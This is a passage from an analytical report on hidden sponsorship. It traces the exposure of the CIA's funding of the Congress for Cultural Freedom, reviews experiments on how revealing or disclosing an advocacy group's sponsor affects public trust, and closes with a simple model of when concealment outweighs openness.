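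The consequences were more serious in Uganda, though their cause is disputed. Rajat Neogy had founded the magazine *Transition* in Kampala with his own money and turned to the CCF only when that ran out. He said he knew nothing about the CIA. In 1968 President Milton Obote's government arrested him for sedition and put him in solitary confinement. Amnesty International adopted him as a prisoner of conscience. Obote denounced the magazine as foreign propaganda, according to Global East Africa's *Rajat Neogy (1938-95)*. Warner writes that the authorities jailed Neogy as "a CIA agent".

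Daily Monitor's *A frightened president, courageous magistrate and the case against Neogy and Mayanja* blames the CIA revelation for Neogy's arrest, yet quotes Robert John Baker, an American official then in Kampala, who thought that the government never used the funding as an excuse to close *Transition*. The magazine had also just published an attack on the government by the politician Abu Mayanja, whom the authorities charged as well. Obote had a motive apart from the CIA funding, since Mayanja was a critic who had nothing to do with the money. The exposure probably mattered because it let Obote present a domestic opponent as a foreign agent.

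Elsewhere in Asia, someone firebombed the house of a Japanese editor affiliated with the CCF, and the Indian government ordered an investigation of the organisation. The people and magazines affected depended on the CCF's good name and had the least say in how it raised its money.

### People who had not known

Members who had not known of the CIA's involvement would look naive if they said they had never noticed anything odd, but if they said they had suspected something, people would ask why they had not looked into it. Warner thinks this dilemma sapped the CCF's morale and pushed its Assembly towards reform.

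Some people in and around the CCF had been careful not to find out who funded it. Laqueur, who co-edited one of its journals, recalled that he did not know "nor did I try very hard to find out". Diana Trilling once heard Norman Thomas, the chairman of the American affiliate, tell the board that he would have to "phone Allen" for funds, meaning the CIA director, Allen Dulles. Nobody on the board protested. The writer Norman Podhoretz, who was hoping for a job at *Encounter* in 1958, had heard the rumours and saw no point in asking, because anyone who knew the truth would have had to deny it.

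After the *New York Times* article in 1966, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and Kristol publicly vouched for the independence and integrity of the CCF's policies and officials. Their assurance did not settle who had funded the group. Galbraith at least knew how the CIA operated, because as ambassador-designate to India in 1961 he had attended a briefing on its plans to subsidise anti-communist newspapers and magazines there. The plans had appalled him. That does not prove he knew the CIA was funding the CCF, but once both his assurance and the briefing were public, a sceptic had less reason to trust his word.

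Warner concludes that "No prominent figure attached to the Congress suffered much real harm". He names Schlesinger, Kristol, Spender and the French writer Raymond Aron, and thinks their reputations for independence were undiminished. Spender's son Matthew wrote that the CCF "elevated and then nearly destroyed my father", and Spender remained bitter about it and refused to read the magazine again. But Margaret Thatcher's government later knighted him, which gives Warner's conclusion some support even in his case.

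Warner's verdict holds only because he limits it to prominent figures. He wrote as a CIA historian with an obvious affection for Josselson, and the people he counts were already famous, lived in democracies and had other places to publish. His list leaves out Neogy, Sayigh and the Japanese editor, though he does report the firebombing. Josselson, who had the most to answer for, also fared badly. He spent his last years in Geneva watching the organisation decay, and only a handful of mourners came to his funeral in 1978.

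### Groups that had hidden nothing

Most of the organisations that reporters named in February 1967 had taken the money, whether or not their members knew. Suspicion also fell on people who had never received any. Kramer reported that foreign students who had come to the United States on the association's exchange programmes now risked spying charges at home, though they had only accepted an invitation.

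The best evidence of wider harm comes from India, where the news arrived during a general election. The American ambassador, Chester Bowles, lamented the damage to close relationships with Indian universities and scholars that had no link to intelligence work. *‘Quiet Americans in India’*, a study of the CIA's reputation there, finds that almost every significant exchange between Indian and American diplomats from the late 1960s to the late 1980s mentioned the agency.

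The scandal also alarmed Britain, which was running its own covert propaganda in India, supplying material to journalists and politicians and paying some of them. The British high commissioner told his staff to stop seeking new contacts and to suspend meetings with existing ones, because a search for the CIA's clients might expose Britain's.

This distrust had other causes besides the *Ramparts* story. The following month Galbraith wrote in the *Washington Post* that Indian authorities had generally known about the CIA's activities, which left-wing parties took as proof of subversion. The agency had in fact tried to influence Indian elections, Soviet intelligence was working to inflame the issue, and in the 1970s Congress published details of CIA assassination plots. Still, proof seems to have made a difference. A 1952 book published in Bombay that accused the CIA of bribing Indian publishers,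 journalists and politicians attracted little attention. After 1967 such books became what the study calls a cottage industry. Accusations that people had once ignored became believable, including many that were false.

### What people argued about in 1967

Braden defended the CIA's secret subsidies by arguing that they had done useful work at a dangerous time. He wrote, for example, that the agency had paid for strong-arm squads in Mediterranean ports so that dockers could unload American supplies over communist opposition. Time thought the article self-flattering and oversimplified, but mostly accurate. The Saturday Evening Post had published Braden's article, but its *Why Americans Don’t Trust the CIA* (2016) concludes that what he left out undermined his case.

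Time also defended the secrecy by arguing that Congress would never have approved the programmes. That is plausible, but it means officials kept the payments secret partly because they expected elected representatives to say no, which was what many critics objected to.

Several beneficiaries, however, said the money had changed nothing. The novelist Colin MacInnes wrote that *Encounter* had let him say things other publications did not want and had never changed a word of his. He also asked why, if the CIA was paying, it hadn't paid more. Berlin said he was pro-American and would not have minded at all if the magazine had declared its source of funding. Hook, Schlesinger and Trilling all stood by the CCF. Several former presidents of the student association also said that nobody had trapped them and that they had considered cooperation patriotic.

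This defence works better for *Encounter* than for the students. Helms, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in private that the agency had simply given the association money and made no effort to guide it. But according to Time, the CIA chose the association's leaders at the end of an all-expenses-paid 14-week seminar and supplied background papers that shaped their positions on international questions. Delegates elected the president, but the candidates had usually come through training programmes that the delegates did not control. The Harvard Crimson also reported that a chosen student signed a security oath before learning what it was for, and was then told that revealing the secret could mean 20 years in prison.

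Critics on the left and right made much the same complaint about the association. Young Americans for Freedom, its conservative rival, rejected the government's claim that the subsidy had covered only foreign work, arguing that money given to a political organisation cannot be divided into "here" and "there". Todd Gitlin and Bob Ross, writing from the New Left, said that the association had allowed open debate and let radicals win small victories while a hidden elite kept control. One former officer said that "the few who knew prostituted us all".

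This charge is the most serious because members could not have discovered the steering by listening to the debates. It is also hard to prove from the outcomes. Warner finds that the CIA monitored the association's political statements mainly to keep them from reducing its influence abroad, which is a narrower aim than running its politics. Still, selecting the leaders would have tilted the debate.

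The historian Christopher Lasch argued that the CCF's leaders had consistently confused cultural freedom with American propaganda, and called their version of it "a hoax". Laqueur complained in a memoir for Partisan Review (1996) that such critics no longer felt any need to discuss what the CCF had said about the Soviet Union, because they thought it had "automatically disqualified itself" by secretly accepting government money.

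Laqueur (1996) thought that later events had vindicated the CCF almost completely, and noted that O'Brien and Lasch had both changed their views. O'Brien did eventually write for *Encounter*. But Soviet archives can only show whether the CCF was right about the Soviet Union, not whether its magazines were equally willing to criticise the United States, which was O'Brien's original complaint. Laqueur's point about the effect on the argument is stronger, because according to Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus*, the standard view of the CCF ever since has been that it was "another CIA operation".

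### How much of the damage came from secrecy

Some of the harm would have happened even if the funding had been open. In October 1953, when *Encounter* was new, T. S. Eliot declined to write for it because it was "obviously published under American auspices". This was 13 years before anyone proved that the CIA was paying. Berlin, by contrast, objected only to the concealment. No record shows how many readers and writers shared each view.

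There is also no group comparable to the CCF that had an open sponsor. The closest comparison is its American affiliate, which suspended its activities in January 1957, ten years before the scandal. The CIA had already decided that the affiliate was too controversial, its left and right wings could not agree about McCarthy, and its members and donors lost interest. Organisations of this kind often close without being exposed, so the end of the CCF in 1979 is weak evidence of the long-term effects of exposure. The resignations, the bans and the loss of Josselson are much better evidence, because they followed within months and for stated reasons.

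The CIA was also an unusual sponsor. It was a secret state agency that had tried to overthrow foreign governments, which frightened people in a way that few private donors could, and it could threaten its collaborators with prison. The timing made the reaction worse, because by 1967 the Vietnam War had turned many students and intellectuals against American foreign policy and left them less inclined to excuse the CIA's funding. The same revelation in 1952 might well have caused less anger on the left and more among conservatives.

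### The ban and the search for open money

The CIA itself came through fairly well. Warner calls the affair one of the worst operational breakdowns in the agency's history, and it had to set up an emergency programme to contain the damage and dispose of ruined projects. But few if any careers suffered, and Helms remained director under both Johnson and Nixon.

President Johnson quickly appointed a panel of three that included Helms and was led by Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state. Sam Brown, who chaired the student association's supervisory board, objected that "Helms Investigating Helms" would not satisfy critics at home, let alone abroad. He wanted Congress to investigate publicly.

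On 24 March 1967, the panel recommended that no federal agency should give covert financial support, directly or indirectly, to any of the nation's educational or private voluntary organisations. It gave practical as well as moral reasons, arguing that secret funding made foreigners doubt the independence of private groups and so undermined the good those groups could do. Johnson accepted the recommendation. The rule did not rule out open government funding, and its wording covered only American organisations.

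Katzenbach's panel also proposed a public-private body to distribute government money openly. Johnson referred the proposal to a committee of members of Congress, officials and private experts under Dean Rusk, who had warned Dulles about exposure six years earlier. Its senior members rarely attended, and the rest argued over the details of competing plans. The committee reported in May 1968, during a presidential primary campaign, and nobody acted on its report.

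The committee had to consider which American political views deserved public support, a question the CIA had avoided through secrecy. According to American Diplomacy (2016), all the magazines the agency funded criticised the United States at times. An open fund would have to defend such grants to people who disliked them, and conservatives had already complained in 1967 that the money went to unreliable friends. No open replacement appeared until 1983, when Congress and the Reagan administration created the National Endowment for Democracy, a private body that makes grants with money Congress publicly approves. The CCF's successor had closed four years earlier.

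## Experiments: what happens to trust when a hidden sponsor is revealed

Few researchers have run experiments on hidden sponsorship. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, searched for journal articles and conference papers on astroturfing from January 1986 to June 2022. They found 2,120 that used the word, but only 41 that dealt exclusively with the subject. Their search would miss research that uses another name for the practice, including the most detailed experiment on exposure, whose designers called it "front-group stealth campaigns".

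### Three front groups and 204 students

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, chose three real American organisations whose names they thought concealed the groups' aims. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Keep America Beautiful promoted education and voluntary clean-ups and opposed government rules on litter. Each had several corporate sponsors, but the researchers mentioned only one: Exxon-Mobil for wetlands, the drug company Merck for Medicare and Pepsi-Cola for litter.

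They expected much of the persuasion to come from the groups' names. Most people pay little attention to policy, so they rely on shortcuts such as "I agree with groups that support my values", and a name like Keep America Beautiful encourages that. People who base their opinion on a name may change their minds when they learn that the name is misleading.

The experiment took four weeks. In the first, students in introductory communication classes at three Midwestern universities gave their opinions on the three policies. The researchers assigned each student to an issue on which the student already favoured government action, and asked for ratings of the front group and its sponsor. In the second week some students read a general warning about front groups, while the rest read an unrelated magazine column. In the third, everyone read a press release of about 440 words, which the researchers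 had adapted from the front group's website. In the fourth, everyone read a news story of about the same length that named the sponsor and exposed the group as a front. The 204 students who finished all four stages gave these average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Before the campaign | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy under attack | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
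| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Front group's image | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.31 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Sponsor's image | 5.25 | 5.36 | 5.19 |

The press release made students slightly less supportive of government action and improved their opinion of the group that issued it. Their opinion of the company behind the group did not change significantly, because they did not know it was involved. A hidden sponsor can shift opinion on an issue this way, but its own reputation does not benefit.

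Exposure then lowered the front group's credibility by more than the press release had raised it, leaving it 0.6 points below where it had started. The sponsor's credibility fell by 0.52 points. Support for the policy only returned to roughly its original level, a milder outcome than the one Laqueur described for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, whose critics stopped discussing its arguments altogether.

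Unlike the ratings of reputation and credibility, the image ratings of both the groups and their sponsors finished about where they began. The image questions covered whether an organisation seemed well managed, successful and innovative, while the reputation and credibility questions included honesty and trustworthiness. The students seem to have decided that these organisations were less honest but no less capable.

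### How far to trust those numbers

Everyone in the experiment read both the press release and the article exposing the sponsor, so no group saw only the press release. Some of the change between the third and fourth weeks might therefore have happened without the article, as people forgot the press release and their support for the policy recovered. Forgetting cannot explain the fall in credibility, however, because it should have returned the front group to its original rating, and both the group and the sponsor ended up well below theirs. The evidence that the article damaged trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it restored support for the policy.

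No students learned the sponsor's name from the start. In the fourth week, they learned from an article that a company was paying, that the group had hidden this, and that the group opposed a policy they liked. Any of the three could have lowered the group's credibility. The third is a particular problem because the researchers deliberately assigned each student an issue on which the front group opposed the student's view. People who agreed with the group's real aims might well have been more forgiving.

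Pfau and colleagues also acknowledge that students' political opinions are less stable than those of older adults, so the experiment may overstate the effects of both the campaign and the exposure. They note too that the experiment made people read texts they would probably have skimmed or ignored at home. The researchers measured each reaction soon after the reading, so the results cannot show whether the loss of trust lasted.

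### Warning people in advance

The warning in the second week was a test of inoculation, a technique the psychologist William McGuire had studied in the early 1960s. People first learn that someone may try to change their minds, which motivates them to defend their views. They then read a weak version of the opposing case and a rebuttal, which gives them practice in arguing back. Pfau's team used a general message about how common and deceptive front groups were, headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead". They attributed it to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group they had invented.

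The warning helped a little. After the press release, support for the policy fell from 5.62 to 5.45 among the 116 students who had read the warning, and from 5.51 to 5.13 among the 88 who had not. The warning explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in students' opinions at each stage. Students who had read that misleading groups were common trusted the front groups they encountered a week later about as much as other students did, with no significant difference in their ratings.

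Exposure undid less of the persuasion among the students who had not been warned. Their support rose only from 5.13 to 5.27, which recovered little more than a third of the loss, while support among the warned students ended at 5.70, slightly higher than it had begun. The near-complete recovery in the whole sample averages these two results. The researchers tested the recovery only for everyone together, and 88 people is a small group, so the shortfall may be chance. But few real audiences will have read a warning about front groups a week before a campaign reaches them, so the unwarned students are a better guide to what happens outside a laboratory. Their results suggest that some of the persuasion can remain after the sponsor is revealed.

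Another experiment found that astroturfing can persuade people on a subject they have probably heard much more about. *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), by Cho, Martens and colleagues, compared people who used astroturf websites about climate change with people who used genuine grassroots websites. Those who used the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming and the human role in it. The two kinds of site also made different arguments, so the result shows that astroturf content can create doubt, but not how much of that doubt depended on hiding the sponsor.

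### A tobacco company's foundation

The students in Pfau's study learned who the sponsor was from an article that also accused the group of deception. A survey by researchers at the University of Bath and elsewhere came closer to testing the effect of the sponsor's name alone. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, pledging it $1 billion over 12 years. The foundation, which the University of Bath says was renamed Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024, described itself as an independent organisation that funded research to end smoking.

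Starting in the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for supposedly independent research bodies that helped cast doubt on the harms of smoking. A 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states forced three of these bodies to close.

In *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, Legg, Bero and Lewandowsky (2024) recruited 1,580 British adults in October 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,337. They randomly assigned each person to read a description drawn from the website of the tobacco company, the foundation or Cancer Research UK, a charity with no tobacco money. Respondents then rated how far they trusted the organisation's scientists, its findings and its use of those findings. Those who read about the foundation answered before and again after learning that the tobacco industry funded it.

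On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.79 for the charity, 5.04 for the foundation and 4.66 for the company. Once people knew who funded the foundation, their trust in it fell to 4.77. The company's science had gained 0.38 points of trust by coming through a separate organisation, and disclosing the funder removed about 70% of that gain. The remaining 0.11 points are small enough to be due to chance.

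As in Pfau's experiment, the revelation damaged people's view of the organisation's motives. Respondents rated the scientists' competence at 4.86 before the funding news and 4.93 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their belief that the scientists were honest and well-meaning fell from 5.06 to 4.71. Trust that the foundation would use its findings for the public good fell the most, from 5.18 to 4.74. An exposed group that responds by defending the quality of its work may therefore be addressing a doubt that few people had.

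More conservative respondents tended to trust Philip Morris more, and their opinion of the foundation fell less when they learned who funded it. Revealing a sponsor does the most damage among people who already dislike that sponsor, so the same revelation could lose a group the trust of one audience but have little effect on another.

The foundation had published its pledge agreement with Philip Morris, so its sponsor was not strictly hidden. The researchers left the funding out of the first description, as a reader might miss it in practice. Legg and colleagues also report that the foundation and the scientists it funds have repeatedly failed to disclose their industry links in full. But the respondents read no accusation of deceit, so the survey measures opinions of tobacco money more than opinions of concealment. The typical respondent also finished the questionnaire in about three minutes.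 Answering the same questions again, moments after reading something unflattering, may have encouraged people to lower their ratings.

Bloomberg Philanthropies paid for the survey through STOP, a project that also supported Legg's time. The article discloses this and states that the funder had no role in the study's design.

### Open and concealed versions of one campaign

*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) came close to isolating the harm done by concealment, because it compared an open and a secret version of one campaign with the same sponsor. The study was based on a real case in Switzerland before a 2013 vote on whether to ban large signing and departure payments for company executives. Economiesuisse, the country's main business federation, spent eight million francs opposing the ban. A student job agency working for the federation's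 public relations firm advertised for people to pose as "critical citizens" and attack the proposal online, using fake email accounts. The federation denied any involvement, and the firm's co-owner said that he and the head of the job agency had acted on their own account.

Lock and Seele set the story in an invented country, Ikmania, and wrote two versions. In one, the advertisement and the denial appeared much as they had in Switzerland. In the other, the federation worked openly with a business students' association, and together they set up a website, gave television interviews and wrote to newspapers. In both versions, the federation opposed the ban and spent eight million euros, so readers always knew who the interested party was.

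German business students rated the organisation's trustworthiness at 2.82 out of 7 in the astroturfing version and 3.58 in the open one. The 0.76-point gap is large, about four-fifths of the typical spread in students' answers. But only 82 people were left after the researchers removed unusable responses, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 0.35 to 1.2 points. Students rated the organisation's authenticity, meaning whether it seemed true to its stated values, at 3.30 and 3.74 respectively, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

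The two versions differ in more than secrecy. The astroturfing one has fake identities and a doubtful denial, and only readers of the open one learn that the federation lost the vote. Some readers may have reacted to the impersonation, which many hidden sponsors never use. The experiment therefore shows the damage done by an aggressive kind of concealment, and a quiet donation through a conduit would probably do less.

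The open campaign's trust rating was also below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because the federation was campaigning against a popular limit on executive pay. Studies of disclosed funding directly measure how much trust a campaign loses by naming its sponsor. A sponsor weighing the risk of exposure would need to compare that loss with the loss when a hidden sponsor is revealed.

The three experiments suggest that revealing deception reduces trust more than revealing the sponsor's name alone. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point when Legg's respondents learned the name. It was about three-quarters of a point lower when Lock and Seele's students read about a deceptive campaign by a sponsor they could identify. In Pfau's experiment, where the news story revealed both the sponsor and the deception, the front group's credibility fell by almost a full point from its peak. But the experiments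 used different questions and different kinds of participants, and only the British survey had a sample that matched the general population in age and sex. That survey also found the smallest drop, as one would expect if students overreact.

Lock and Seele measured first impressions of an invented organisation, within 20 minutes, so their evidence does not support their warning that astroturfing may create "irreversible distrust".

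### Losses for groups that did nothing wrong

Archives give only indirect evidence of spillover, such as the distrust of Americans in India after 1967. *Poisoning the Well* (Walker and Le, 2022) was the first experimental study of whether revealing one group's secret patron reduces trust in advocacy groups in general.

Walker and Le ran two survey experiments. In each, participants read about a local advocacy organisation that turned out to be a front, for a company in the first experiment and for a think tank in the second. Some read that the sponsor was highly reputable, others that it had a poor reputation, and the rest read nothing about its reputation. Varying this was sensible because a single notorious sponsor might have produced a strong reaction on its own.

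Trust in advocacy groups overall fell by a statistically significant amount in both experiments. Because think tanks usually have no product to protect, the result for them suggests that the decline is not simply a reaction to corporate self-interest, and that a secret sponsor with political or intellectual aims can hurt other groups too. The declines are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may have been too small to change how a legislator or donor would treat an honest group.

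Walker and Le call the mechanism behind the decline "categorical stigmatization". People usually trust advocacy organisations because they assume that such groups speak for their members. Few people can check whether a particular group does, so their trust rests partly on the type of organisation it appears to be. When a group that looked genuine is revealed as a front, people lose some trust in every group that looks similar, including those that do speak for their members.

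General cynicism could produce the same result. A story about a fake local group might sour people on politics and lead them to give lower ratings to anything political. If the stigma attaches to advocacy groups as a category, trust in unrelated institutions such as hospitals should hold steady, whereas cynicism could also lower trust in courts and newspapers.

Pfau's warning message also makes spillover look less automatic. Pfau warned students that front groups were common and deceptive, which is much the same lesson people are supposed to draw when a front group is exposed, yet the students did not rate the next group any lower. They may have distrusted front groups in general without recognising a real one, since front groups choose names that make them look genuine. Or a general warning may be weaker than a specific scandal. If the first explanation is right, spillover might show up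 more in surveys about "advocacy groups" than in decisions about a particular organisation that people know and like.

Lock and Seele suggest spillover as one reason why their open campaign earned so little trust. Students who thought such campaigns were more common also trusted the organisation less, whichever version they had read. This is weak evidence of spillover because the students gave both answers in the same sitting, so distrustful students may have assumed that such campaigns were common. Lock and Seele also had no measure of how the students would have rated an open campaign in a country where nobody had heard of astroturfing.

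These experiments measure spillover over minutes, so they cannot show whether it fades by the following week or builds up over several scandals, as the Indian record suggests it can. They also do not show whether spillover is greater for groups in the same field as the exposed one. Revealing a child-safety coalition's secret sponsor might damage trust in other child-safety groups far more than trust in a wildlife charity, and questions about advocacy groups in general would not reveal the difference.

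### What remains untested

Limited searches found no replication of these experiments, and no experiment that revealed a hidden sponsor behind an AI advocacy group. The participants were students or members of the public, whereas many AI groups direct their work at legislators, officials and journalists. These professionals have more reason to examine a group's arguments closely, so they might rely less on its name and react less to news about its funding. But they might also punish concealment more severely, because they risk embarrassment if they have repeated the group's claims.

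Judging by the British tobacco survey, people's opinions of the sponsor matter too. Few respondents probably admired Philip Morris. AI companies and the philanthropies that fund safety groups have both supporters and opponents, so the same revelation might affect different audiences quite differently.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for AI policy based on scientific evidence for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The paper argues that policymakers might have interpreted the article very differently had they known about these ties, which an experiment could test.

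A job at a company is not a payment for advocacy, so the case is not strictly hidden sponsorship. But the psychology is similar, and the evidence from students and the British public suggests that policymakers who learned of the ties would probably have more doubts about the authors' motives but think no less of their expertise. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff the same article with and without the authors' affiliations.

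## Experiments: what it costs to name the sponsor from the start

A group loses trust when its hidden sponsor is exposed, but it may also lose trust by naming the sponsor from the start, especially if many people dislike that sponsor. Secrecy is the worse choice only if it does more damage than openness would have, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Researchers have measured the effect of naming a sponsor in election advertising, medicine and paid advice, but seldom alongside the effect of exposure.

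### Advertisements that name their donors

Groups that voters have never heard of pay for many American election advertisements. In *Reading the Fine Print?*, a policy brief on issue advertising, Lesenyie reports that people generally judged unknown interest groups credible and accepted their advice. But when an advertisement named a sponsor they did not find credible, a significant number rejected its argument.

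Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack ad from an unknown group and varied how much they learned about the interests behind it. Those who saw the donors' names were more supportive of the candidate under attack. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, compared attack ads from an unknown group with attack ads from the rival candidate. The group's ad did more damage than the candidate's, but the two were equally effective once viewers knew the group's donors. Groups with small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large ones, so a genuine grassroots group should not expect to benefit from publishing its donor list.

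A larger experiment suggests that these effects can be modest. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated two invented candidates for a state senate, then watched a professionally made advertisement attacking one of them. Versions of the advertisement differed only in the closing disclaimer. One named a group, USA Forward, and another added that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". A third listed four top donors, who had each given $1.1 million to $3 million.

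Erickson's rating fell by more than a point on a five-point scale after every version of the advertisement. It fell slightly less when viewers saw the top donors, but the difference from the version with no disclaimer could be due to chance. More people were willing to vote for him after the top-donor version than after the one stating that the donors were secret. A Yale law professor had proposed the latter disclaimer as a remedy for dark money, but it did little to weaken the attack.

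Viewers liked USA Forward least when the disclaimer named its donors, though not reliably less than when it gave only the group's name or admitted that its donors were secret. Naming the donors seems to have hurt the group somewhat, but it kept most of its power to persuade. The advertisement also complained about Erickson's "special interests", which may have made viewers of every version think about money and so hidden some of the difference.

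Funding may matter even less when voters have other information. Thomas Robinson ran a survey experiment on governors' races and ballot initiatives (direct public votes on proposed laws). According to Durham University's *Information about political funding unlikely to sway voters*, his respondents were more likely to vote based on party and policy than on the source of funding.

### Doctors and drug-company trials

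Doctors are a harder test than voters because they are trained to judge clinical trials. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial's design and in whether they named the funder as a large drug company, named it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or named no funder.

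The doctors could tell good methods from bad. But they still found drug-company trials less credible and were less willing to act on them, and they marked down strong trials about as much as weak ones, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). The NIH's name inspired the most confidence of the three, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. So naming a funder can produce more trust than naming none, if the audience respects the funder.

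The doctors knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, so some may have been more sceptical than they would be at work. By contrast, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, an experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on confidence. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a review on a health policy blog, also mentions studies in which patients placed more trust in doctors who disclosed their own ties. The effect of disclosure on trust seems to depend heavily on the funder and the audience.

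### When disclosure changes the advice

The experiments on advertisements and trials changed only the label, but people may also behave differently after declaring an interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make advice more biased. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes their main experiment in full.

The researchers asked students to guess the value of the coins in six jars. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. "Advisers" could examine it closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this. The 147 students produced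 these averages per jar:

| | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
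| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers who had to disclose their interest inflated their suggestions more than twice as much as those who kept it secret. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Estimators who were warned discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who were not, while the advice was $4 higher. The differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

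Most students underestimated the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth, which makes the estimators' results harder to interpret. Cain's team therefore repeated the test with 261 people and the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which participants could judge better. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a secret interest in high guesses suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394.

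In later experiments, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good past advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these designs made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers can usually say, often truthfully, that they believed their own advice.

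Cain and Banker write about medicine, but their point applies at least as well to policy advocacy. No experimenter announces the true cost of an AI law in the next round, so a group that overstates the cost can plausibly claim to have believed its estimate. But advocacy groups have rivals eager to correct them. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy, who also used coin jars, conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen biased advice but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

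The coin experiment is mildly encouraging for sponsors, because an openly funded group can argue harder and regain some of the influence it loses by naming its sponsor, though this leaves its audience worse off. Openness may therefore do the sponsor little harm and still not give the public better arguments.

### Admitting to the use of AI

No published experiment seems to test an AI company as the openly named sponsor of an advocacy group. The nearest recent work concerns people who admit to using AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and consistently found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in both individuals and organisations, because audiences saw them as less legitimate. Trust fell less among people who already thought well of AI.

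*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use brought a penalty whether or not participants already suspected it. An advocacy group should therefore not assume that naming its sponsor will do no harm because everyone has guessed. But the size of the penalty may differ, because naming a corporate funder reveals an interest in the outcome, while admitting to AI use reveals a shortcut.

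### When hiding pays

A simple model can combine the costs of openness and exposure. Measure everything against the audience's trust in the group before the campaign. Let *g* be the credibility that the group gains while its sponsor stays hidden, *c* the credibility it loses if someone exposes the sponsor, and *d* the credibility it gains if it names the sponsor from the start, which can be negative. Let *p* be the chance of exposure. A hidden sponsor leads to a gain of *g* with probability 1 − *p* and a loss of *c* with probability *p*, so hiding pays only if

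(1 − *p*)*g* − *pc* > *d*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *g* − *p*(*g* + *c*) > *d*, and therefore

*p* < (*g* − *d*) / (*g* + *c*)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If the chance of exposure is higher than that, the group does better by being open.

The front-group experiment by Pfau and colleagues gives two of the three values, a *g* of 0.37 and a *c* of 0.60. If an open campaign would have left credibility unchanged, *d* is zero and the break-even risk is 0.37 / 0.97, or 38%. If the yearly risk of exposure is 10%, the chance that the sponsor has been exposed is 34% after four years and 41% after five, so by the end of the fifth year hiding the sponsor has a worse expected effect on credibility than naming it.

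The result depends heavily on *d*, which Pfau's team did not measure:

| Effect of open sponsorship on credibility (*d*) | Break-even risk | Year in which a 10% yearly risk passes it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 (as bad as exposure) | 100% | Never |
| −0.30 | 69% | 12th |
| 0 | 38% | 5th |
| +0.20 | 18% | 2nd |

A sponsor whose name is poison has a strong selfish reason to hide, and one that people respect has almost none.

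Two of the earlier experiments make it possible to estimate the break-even risk without the missing value, because that risk depends on only two gaps: how much better the group does hidden than open (*g* − *d*), and how much better it does open than exposed (*d* + *c*). In the British tobacco survey, trust in the foundation was 0.27 points higher before people learned who funded it. In the Swiss-inspired study of executive pay, students trusted the open campaign 0.76 points more than the deceptive one. Dividing the first gap by the sum of the two gives 0.27 / 1.03, or a break-even risk of 26%. With a 10% yearly risk of exposure, the cumulative risk passes that level in the third year.

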